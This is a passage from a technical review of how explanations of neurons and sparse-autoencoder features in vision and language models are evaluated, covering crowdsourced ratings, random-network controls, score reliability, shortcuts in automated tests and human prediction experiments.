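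This rating used only top images, so it measured only recall. DnD also had an advantage because its own procedure selected the ten images.

Comparing automatic descriptions with ones that people have already written avoids the need for new ratings, but it has worked badly. Bai and colleagues tried this with the descriptions collected for MILAN and found that giving every unit the one-word description "depictions" scored higher than any real method. They suspected that the people who wrote the descriptions had disagreed too much for their wording to serve as a standard.

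### The cost of going beyond the top images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead estimated each explanation's correlation with the unit over all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Their paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, is the published version of the crowdsourcing study that appeared as a preprint in 2025. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each task, a rater saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that fit. A task cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image, so three ratings of every image would cost $600 for one explanation of one unit. Testing five explanations for each of 200 units would cost $600,000.

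Most of that money would buy labels that hardly affect the result. The correlation averages one product per image, the standardised activation times the standardised concept label, and an image whose product is close to zero barely changes it. The most efficient sample therefore includes each image with a probability proportional to the size of its product. Nobody knows the labels before the raters answer, so Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's estimates of them to set these probabilities, $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$. They then mixed in some purely random sampling in case SigLIP was wrong:

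$$q(x_i) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}$$

To correct for the uneven sampling, they multiplied each image's contribution by $\frac{1/N}{q(x_i)}$. The random part guarantees that this multiplier never exceeds 5.

The imaginary unit described earlier activates only on the 100 dogs among 50,000 images. If SigLIP recognised all the dogs, about 144 of 180 draws would land on dogs, with some dogs drawn more than once, and the remaining 36 on other images. In the published experiments, guided sampling needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues had reported about 30 times fewer in the preprint.

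### Why a few wrong labels matter

Raters also make mistakes, and for a rare concept even a small error rate has a large effect. Suppose somebody labels all 50,000 images for the explanation "dogs" and gets 1% of them wrong at random. Of the 100 dogs, 99 receive the correct label. Of the 49,900 other images, 499 receive the label "dog" by mistake, so five out of six images labelled "dog" show no dog. The correlation of a perfect explanation falls from 1 to

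$$r = \frac{0.00198 - 0.002 \times 0.01196}{\sqrt{0.002 \times 0.998 \times 0.01196 \times 0.98804}} \approx 0.40$$

More generally, if a share $p$ of images truly fit the explanation and raters err at random with probability $\eta$, the share they label as fitting is $s = p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\eta$. The errors multiply the true correlation by

$$(1 - 2\eta)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{s(1-s)}}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues checked ratings for ten ResNet-50 units against ImageNet's labels and found that about 23% were wrong. At that error rate, noise multiplies the true correlation by 0.06 for "dogs", which fits 100 images, and by 0.46 for "animals", which fits 10,000. True correlations of 1 and 0.09 would therefore be measured as about 0.06 and 0.04. Such noise lowers all scores and hides most of the difference between a correct explanation and one that is far too broad.

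Taking the majority of three independent ratings would reduce the error rate only to 13%, and the correlation for "dogs" would still be about 0.10. Guided sampling doesn't solve the problem either. Each of the 36 draws without a dog represents nearly 1,400 images, so wrongly labeling just one of them as a dog image would add nearly 1,400 false dog images to the estimate and cut the estimated correlation of a perfect explanation to 0.26.

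A majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. If few images show dogs, two votes out of three for "dog" are more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. When $k$ of $m$ raters say yes and the probability before any ratings is $\beta$, the label becomes

$$c_i = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

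With three raters, $\eta = 0.23$ and their fixed value of $\beta = 0.05$, this gives:

| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

In a second version, $\beta$ is SigLIP's estimate for the image. If SigLIP gives a blurry photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog, two votes out of three raise this to 97%. If it gives a photograph of a car a 0.1% chance, the same votes raise it only to 0.3%, so almost no dogs are counted by mistake.

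Combining ratings in this way cut the number needed to about a third. Together with guided sampling, it reduced the study's cost about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. In the test on ten units, estimates from 180 images and three raters differed from the true correlation by about 20% on average with SigLIP's $\beta$ and 25% with the fixed $\beta$.

Those errors are much smaller than the dog example suggests. If all mistakes were random, the fixed version would give "dogs" a correlation of about 0.17, an error of 83%. But raters probably make most of their mistakes on difficult images. They may mistake a wolf for a dog but will seldom mistake a bus for one, and guided sampling shows them many difficult images. The 23% may therefore overstate how often they mislabel ordinary images.

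### The newer methods lose their lead

The main study covered 100 randomly chosen units in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 feed-forward neurons near the end of a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. Both networks were trained on ImageNet. For every pairing of a unit with an explanation, three raters judged each of 180 images, at $2.16 per pairing. The budget covered five methods, so the researchers first scored eight with SigLIP alone to choose which to include. Network Dissection and MILAN scored lowest overall and were among those excluded.

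The five methods included INVERT (from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*), which picks the dataset label with the highest AUC. They also included Linear Explanations, the weighted sums of concepts that Oikarinen and Weng fit to all of a unit's activations. All five were limited to one concept or description per unit. The table gives average correlations for both versions of Bayes' rule.

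| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP's $\beta$ | ViT-B-16, SigLIP's $\beta$ | ResNet-50, fixed $\beta$ | ViT-B-16, fixed $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. DnD no longer beat CLIP-Dissect on either network, although raters had preferred it by a wide margin when they saw only top images. This may be because the two studies covered different layers and the newer one ran DnD with Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the same change would also occur if DnD's descriptions fit the top ten images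 and little else.

MAIA's experiments did not help it much either. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that both language-model methods write overly specific descriptions because they concentrate on strong activations. They also found that the quality of these descriptions varied more from unit to unit. MAIA produced one of the best explanations in the study, "vibrant green elements in nature", but it returned "undetermined selectivity" for some units. It gave no description for about 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the ViT units on the first run. Labelling all 2,048 units in the ResNet layer would take about 255 hours with MAIA on the researchers' hardware, compared with 55 hours for DnD and 5 minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

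The agent ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and current models are far more capable. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried open models instead, the models failed to write working code or lost track of the images. *AnyBottle* now runs a compact version of MAIA on local models. A better model would probably return fewer empty or erratic descriptions. But if its exemplar tool returned only the strongest activations, its descriptions could still be too narrow unless it also tested weaker ones.

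The lead of Linear Explanations is less secure than it appears in the first two columns. The method built its explanations from SigLIP's concept estimates, and SigLIP also supplied $\beta$ in the test of those explanations. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, the same mistake can affect both the explanations and the test. With the fixed $\beta$, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16). Linear Explanations stayed ahead when SigLIP 2 replaced SigLIP as the source of $\beta$, but the two models are closely related and may make the same mistakes.

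In another test, which used neither raters nor SigLIP's scores, the researchers found the ResNet-50 unit whose explanation was closest in wording to the name of a class from a different dataset, then checked how well that unit picked out images of the class. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, units found through Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for DnD. On 365 kinds of places, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect both scored 0.73. These results support the broad ranking more than the size of Linear Explanations' lead. The researchers had a stake in the outcome because members of the group had developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and DnD, although that gave them no reason to favour one of these three over the others.

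### Methods, units or raters

Even the winner's average correlation was about 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. The explanations may be poor, the units may have no good explanation, or the raters may have made the measurement unreliable.

The raters are partly responsible for the low scores. They agreed with one another only weakly, with a Fleiss's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten test units, they reached 0.77. Carelessness does not explain the whole gap, because those units had clear concepts, while some of the explanations in the main study were hard for anyone to apply. But scores were also low when SigLIP replaced the raters, with Linear Explanations averaging 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B-16 across all the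 units in each layer. Unless SigLIP's mistakes are as damaging as the raters', better raters would raise the scores by perhaps a third and still leave them low.

The low scores are also partly due to the methods, because different methods scored differently on the same units. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations averaged almost twice MAIA's score. Some of the weakest results reflect a poor match between method and network. Many late units in an ImageNet classifier respond to animal species, but Network Dissection's dataset, Broden, has few labels for them. The method might do better on earlier layers or on a network trained to recognise places. It is also designed for a grid of activations, and the ViT neurons gave only one number per image.

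Limiting Linear Explanations to one concept per unit also lowered their correlation, by SigLIP's scores, from 0.38 to 0.24 on ResNet-50 and from 0.35 to 0.30 on ViT-B-16, where the method used only 1.8 concepts on average without the limit. However, using more concepts does not guarantee a higher correlation. La Rosa and colleagues' Clustered Compositional Explanations used up to 15 concepts and scored only 0.15 and 0.06.

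Some units are harder to explain than others. Neuron 2187 in ViT-B-16 seems to activate only on ibex and other mountain goats, and it was one of several ViT neurons whose best explanations scored above 0.5 with the same raters and methods. Neuron 108 in ResNet-50 activates on both trains and invertebrates, so no single natural concept could score well. No ResNet unit had a very high score. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to units that respond to several things and are active on a large share of images. They expect language-model methods to do better on sparse features, whose strongest activations may be more typical of their other activations.

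## Whether automated scores measure the explanation

The argument's third premise is that if machines are to explain millions of features, machines also have to check the explanations. Some scoring formulas barely change the score when an explanation is far too broad. Even a good formula gives a misleading score if something goes wrong earlier, when software chooses the test texts, marks their tokens or passes them to a scorer.

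Suppose a sparse feature has the explanation "days of the week" and an automated score of 0.85. The score could fail in three ways:

- It lacks *validity* if it measures something other than the explanation. "Brass instruments" might have scored 0.85 for the same feature.
- It lacks *reliability* if it changes when it should not. A test of the same explanation on ten other excerpts might give 0.60.
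- It lacks *sensitivity to the model* if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A feature from a network with random weights might also score 0.85.

A score can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. If a feature in an untrained network activates only on days of the week, the explanation is correct and the score of 0.85 is justified, but the score provides no information about the effects of training.

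### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sensitivity on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

1. The ordinary trained model.
2. A model with random numbers in place of all the trained weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals.
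3. The same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.
4. The model as it was before training began.
5. A control, which is the trained model with a fresh random embedding every time a token appears.

Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing, or judging whether marked tokens fit the explanation. In the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

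The control suggests why random networks score so well. In an untrained network, "Tuesday" still enters as the same list of numbers every time. The random weights change those numbers, but the results are similar wherever the word appears, so an SAE can find a direction for it, and "the word Tuesday" is an accurate explanation of that direction. In the control, "Tuesday" enters as different numbers each time, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to find.

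Heap and colleagues make the same point with a small model of superposition. Let $z$ be a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and let the matrix $D$ pack them into a shorter list $x = Dz$. A layer with random weights $W$ then produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The features in $z$ are as sparse as before, and only their directions have changed, to the columns of $WD$. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions between layers, and in simulations a small random network with such functions seemed to make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of language or add some of their own.

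The fuzzing scores may therefore measure the explanations accurately, since features of a random network can be simple and easy to describe. It would be a mistake to treat a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. A respondent in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly accepts the results as valid, finds it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data, and adds that the scoring pipeline may explain part of the similarity.

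A different measure did separate trained from random networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its top examples, and then the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. But entropy can't replace the score, because the control had high entropy throughout even though its features were nearly impossible to explain.

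Automated scores are sometimes sensitive to training. Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 finding that these scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts often correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

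The scores can also differ between kinds of trained networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o mini explained 100 of this model's neurons and then judged whether each neuron was active or silent on 20 new excerpts, with an average accuracy of 0.866. The average was 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. A score that measured only properties of text would not differ this much between networks. Scoring an untrained network with the same sparse design would show how much of the advantage comes from training.

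### Random parts in the autoencoder

An SAE has an *encoder* and a *decoder*. The encoder calculates each feature's activation from the model's internal state, so it determines which inputs activate the feature. The decoder stores one direction per feature and combines the directions of the active features to reconstruct the state. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE instead.

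In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions start at random, and training can turn each one by up to 37 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction). Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 features from each SAE on 100 excerpts per feature, half of which activated the feature. The soft-frozen version had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

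The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. The internal state of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a direction at right angles to the start. Each feature can therefore turn substantially towards a pattern in the data. Explanations also describe which inputs activate a feature, and this depends on the encoder, which is free to learn.

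Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of explanation scores. What activates each feature then depends only on random weights and a learned threshold. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7. They resemble the random directions in BERT that annotators found meaningful, so a good score for a single feature is weak evidence that the SAE learned it. But most of the random features scored lower, so the automated score did reflect the difference between a random encoder and a trained one.

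Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and made some features far more common than others. All four SAE designs reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71% of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Individual features therefore need to be checked even when reconstruction is good. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict against SAEs.

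Retraining SAEs offers another check. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Features that nearly always reappeared had higher detection scores than those that almost never did, and were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score.

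A feature can look interpretable but fail to recur when the SAE is retrained, so retraining adds information that a score for a single SAE lacks. But a feature can be real even if it doesn't recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that failed to recur in GPT-2 still occupied much the same region of the internal state in every SAE, as if each SAE had divided that region differently.

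### Scoring the same feature again

Two SAEs can only be compared by their scores if those scores stay roughly the same when someone repeats the measurement. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the FADE measure of whether strong activations occur only on the described concept. They varied one choice at a time:

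- the text corpus, with two collections of general text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code
- the draw of examples, with five random sets of ten excerpts from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation
- the SAE, with three designs

For all but the last, they calculated the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC):

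$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. The ICC is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time, and about 0 if two scores of one feature differ as much as the scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor. The table lists results for Pythia first, then Apertus.

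| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing explanations hardly changed their simulation and detection scores, so those scores depend more on an explanation's meaning than on its wording. The same model wrote the paraphrases and produced the scores, which may make this result look better than it is. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even in this test.

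Changing the examples affected simulation scores far more. Five draws of examples for one Pythia feature produced almost identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 each time.

Some of this instability affected all the features at once. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. An average over 239 features has a standard error of only about 0.02, so chance differences in the excerpts picked for each feature can't explain gaps this large. Something about each draw must have raised or lowered the scores together. Such a shared change lowers the ICC but doesn't change the order of the features.

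However, the order of the features also changed. With simulation and purity, as with detection's AUC, the ten best features in different draws overlapped only at chance level. But after paraphrasing, about nine of the top ten features on Apertus stayed the same under simulation and detection.

For detection, the small number of test excerpts is probably part of the reason. The scorer gave yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten non-activating excerpts, so each answer counted for 0.05 of the score. The scores of different Pythia features in a single draw had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so one changed answer could move a feature past many others.

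Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each choice. SAE design contributed 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of metric and model, and 15% for detection on Apertus. The draw contributed about half the variance in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity scores. These figures are approximate, and the paper gives the draw's share for simulation on Pythia as 50% in one place and 59% in another. They also depend on the alternatives chosen, because replacing web text with computer code is a large change, while the three SAE designs may have been similar.

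Variation in scores across corpora can also be legitimate. A feature that responds to a programming construct should score differently on Wikipedia, which has few examples of it. But this can't easily explain the results for the Pile and C4. Both contain general text, yet their lists of the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped less than chance would predict.

### How test items reveal the answer

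A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a simple rule could do on the usual tests without reading the explanation or the text. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random sparse features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 windows of text that activate the feature and five that do not.

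The software that prepares the test marks tokens in these windows as follows:

1. In each activating window, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that window.
2. It counts all the tokens with any activation in these windows, averages the counts and rounds up. Call the result $n$.
3. In each non-activating window, it marks $n$ tokens, regardless of what they say.

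Steps 1 and 2 use different standards. If three neighbouring tokens in an activating window have activations of 10, 2 and 1, only the first gets a mark, but all three count towards $n$. Non-activating windows therefore have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating windows. For one feature, every activating window had one mark and every non-activating window had two, so a person could have answered all 25 items correctly by counting marks.

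Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a window has exactly $n$ marks and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating windows, was 0.969. The language models given the explanations scored 0.838.

The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because Chen supplied the value of $n$, which the software calculates from the activations. Another rule uses only the marks in a run and answers "yes" if a window has fewer marks than the window with the most. It scored 0.905, and 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844. On a much smaller set of 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

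Other tests have different shortcuts. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples so that the most active token is usually the ninth of 17, which means a prediction based only on position can score well. If 20 windows had activation 1 on the ninth token and 0 elsewhere, and five had no activation, predicting 1 on the ninth token of all 25 and 0 elsewhere would give a correlation of 0.89. In the real data, where neighbouring tokens are often active too, the same prediction had an average correlation of 0.73.

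In OpenAI's simulation data, each neuron's five top-activating excerpts come first in the file. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. Across 400 neurons, this gave an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations from the explanations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used it. The result shows how high a score one can get by recognising the right excerpts, without knowing which words in them activate the neuron. An explanation that correctly names the topic of those excerpts should get credit for that, but a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from it.

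### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

A rule can beat a language model on a test even if the model doesn't use that rule. To check whether the marks had affected the scores, Chen replaced the marks in the non-activating windows with sets of marks taken from activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about chance. The score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models used in the stored runs, was 0.861 before the change and moved by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks.

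The evidence on the position of the marks is less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, accepted activating windows 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark. Llama accepted them only about 4 points less often, which suggests that difficulty in judging such windows is not the only reason for Gemini's drop. Neither model accepted activating windows less often when they had as many marks as non-activating windows typically have.

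A scorer trained on such data may be more vulnerable. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from explanations and Neuronpedia's windows, which reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, 83% as high. It still had the text as input, so it may have learned which kinds of words tend to activate features, as well as where the active token usually is.

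To remove the position clue, Chen ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and cut 64-token windows at random distances from the active token. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 features when it was given the correct explanations, and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled between features. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the correlations were 0.194 with correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models' scores did depend on the explanation, and most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within a window.

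This is the best evidence here that automated scoring can be valid. But half of each feature's windows contained an activating token and the rest were random, and this mix seldom reveals when an explanation is too broad.

Chen's results also don't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's windows and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's windows, but further tests showed that this was because those windows were shorter, not because of the active token's position. Chen could not establish how well the test would detect distorted rankings, so the shortcuts may still have caused some distortion.

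One published comparison proved hard to reproduce. An SAE with 131,000 features had scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. When Chen rescored samples from both with Llama 3.1 70B, the larger SAE scored about 0.02 lower, whether or not the marks contained clues. Both differences were within the margin of error. A gap of 0.03 between two SAEs is therefore too small to mean much without repeated measurements.

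### Controls for automated scores

To test sensitivity, Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring features from a randomised copy of the network alongside those from the trained one. They also recommend measuring how abstract features are, since a high average score may come from features that respond to single words. Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly random SAEs as a minimum standard. If a new SAE design clearly outperforms them, its scores are stronger evidence that it has learned meaningful features.

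To test reliability, van der Ben and colleagues propose a *stability check*, in which researchers score the same features several times while changing one choice, by default the random draw of examples. Researchers should treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5, and should not rely on the ranking if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Papers should also report the corpus, the number of examples and the method of selecting them, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

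Chen recommends four changes to how researchers build tests and report scores:

1. Next to every score, report the best result from a rule that ignores the explanation.
2. Cut text windows at random distances from the active token, and run the network with the marker that normally opens a text. When Chen left out this marker, the recalculated activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was present.
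3. Mark non-activating windows in the same pattern as activating ones.
4. For simulation, report separately how well the predictions distinguish tokens within the same excerpt.

Under Chen's standard, a score is evidence about an explanation only if the real explanation beats every such rule and a shuffled explanation does not. The stored fuzzing scores fail it because counting marks does better than the real explanations, even though Llama's score did not depend on the marks.

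Each control can miss a problem that another would reveal. In discussing the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, Chen points out that repeating a test with new examples won't expose a clue that is present every time. Comparing the results with those from a random network won't expose it either, because the clue can raise the scores of both trained and random features. Shuffling the explanations shows that the scorer uses them, but a correct explanation of a feature in a random network would also pass that test.

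Van der Ben and colleagues made about 6,000 calls to a language model over six hours to run five draws of the controls for about 240 Pythia features. Researchers with millions of features could run the same check on a random sample instead of on every feature. This would show how far to trust the average score, but not which of the remaining explanations are wrong.

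## Whether people can predict what a feature responds to

A person can find a label convincing without being able to use it to predict what a unit responds to. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs above the label "dogs" will probably agree that the label fits, but may still be unable to say which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The fourth premise of the argument for scaling requires that people can make such predictions, so their agreement with a label is not enough to support it.

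### Understanding as prediction

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves people's predictions on new inputs:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

An explanation's utility depends on how often people would be right without it. Suppose people are right 80% of the time with an explanation. Its utility is 30 percentage points if they would otherwise be right 50% of the time, but only 10 points if common sense alone would get them to 70%.

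A prediction experiment measures what people have learned about a unit, without requiring them to put it into words. Raters who judge written labels instead check whether images fit a phrase someone else supplied, so their ratings measure how well the phrase describes the images.

### Choosing between two images

The standard experiment comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used InceptionV1, the network that contains the fur-texture unit. Each trial works as follows:

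1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it least. The references are either exemplars or feature visualisations.
2. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the photograph that activates the unit more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the correct answer.

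For the fur unit, the strongly activating references might show shaggy dogs, while one new photograph might show a terrier and the other a beach. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with exemplars, 82% with feature visualisations, and close to 50% with no references. With exemplars, their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with exemplars and 72% with feature visualisations. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy dropped to 73% for exemplars and 64% for feature visualisations.

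Borowski and colleagues had included exemplars only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to outperform feature visualisations, which in theory should isolate what matters more precisely. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Using units that other researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret didn't help much either.

One objection is that exemplars had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That justifies the choice of test images, but it doesn't explain how people got the answers right. A participant can match a terrier to a row of shaggy dogs without learning whether the unit responds to fur, ears or the lawn behind them.

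People's impressions did not reliably indicate how well they did. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the feature visualisations were, and their average rating was neutral. For some difficult units, the researchers could not work out how participants had found the right image.

### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a stricter test that participants could not pass by matching whole scenes. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Each square was filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. In one copy the square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit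 more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering a paw.

The study had 323 participants recruited online, each of whom saw one type of reference or none.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Exemplars, alone, partly blurred or mixed with visualisations | 66% to 67% |

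Either kind of explanation therefore raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 30 to 40 in the earlier experiment. People without references beat chance because some guessing rules work for most units. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

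Much of the success in the first experiment may have come from matching scenes, but the two results are not directly comparable. Covering part of a photograph often changes the activation only a little, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the size of the change. A fixed-size square also can't cover an eye without covering part of the face. Results varied widely between units. A unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy to predict, but accuracy for most others was close to chance or slightly above it.

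### Nine models and no gain from scale

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. There were two reasons to hope that newer networks would be easier to understand. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. Larger models also have more units, so superposition may be less necessary.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the two-choice experiment on nine image models. They chose the models so that comparing them would show the effects of different design choices.

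| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, a vision transformer |
| Training images | 1 million for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, 400 million for their CLIP versions |
| Resistance to deliberately misleading images | ResNet-50 and a robust version of it |

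The study drew 84 random units from each model, spread over many layers, and had 30 people judge each unit. Including further tests, it covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks.

With exemplars, people answered correctly in about 80% of trials for every model. If they recognised the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be $k + (1-k)/2$, so 80% corresponds to recognising it in 60% of trials. People did no better with any other model than with GoogLeNet, and slightly worse with ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand.

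Feature visualisations helped less than exemplars in all seven models for which the researchers made them, and they helped least in the more accurate models. Visualisations of the robust ResNet-50 were clearly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but still less useful than exemplars.

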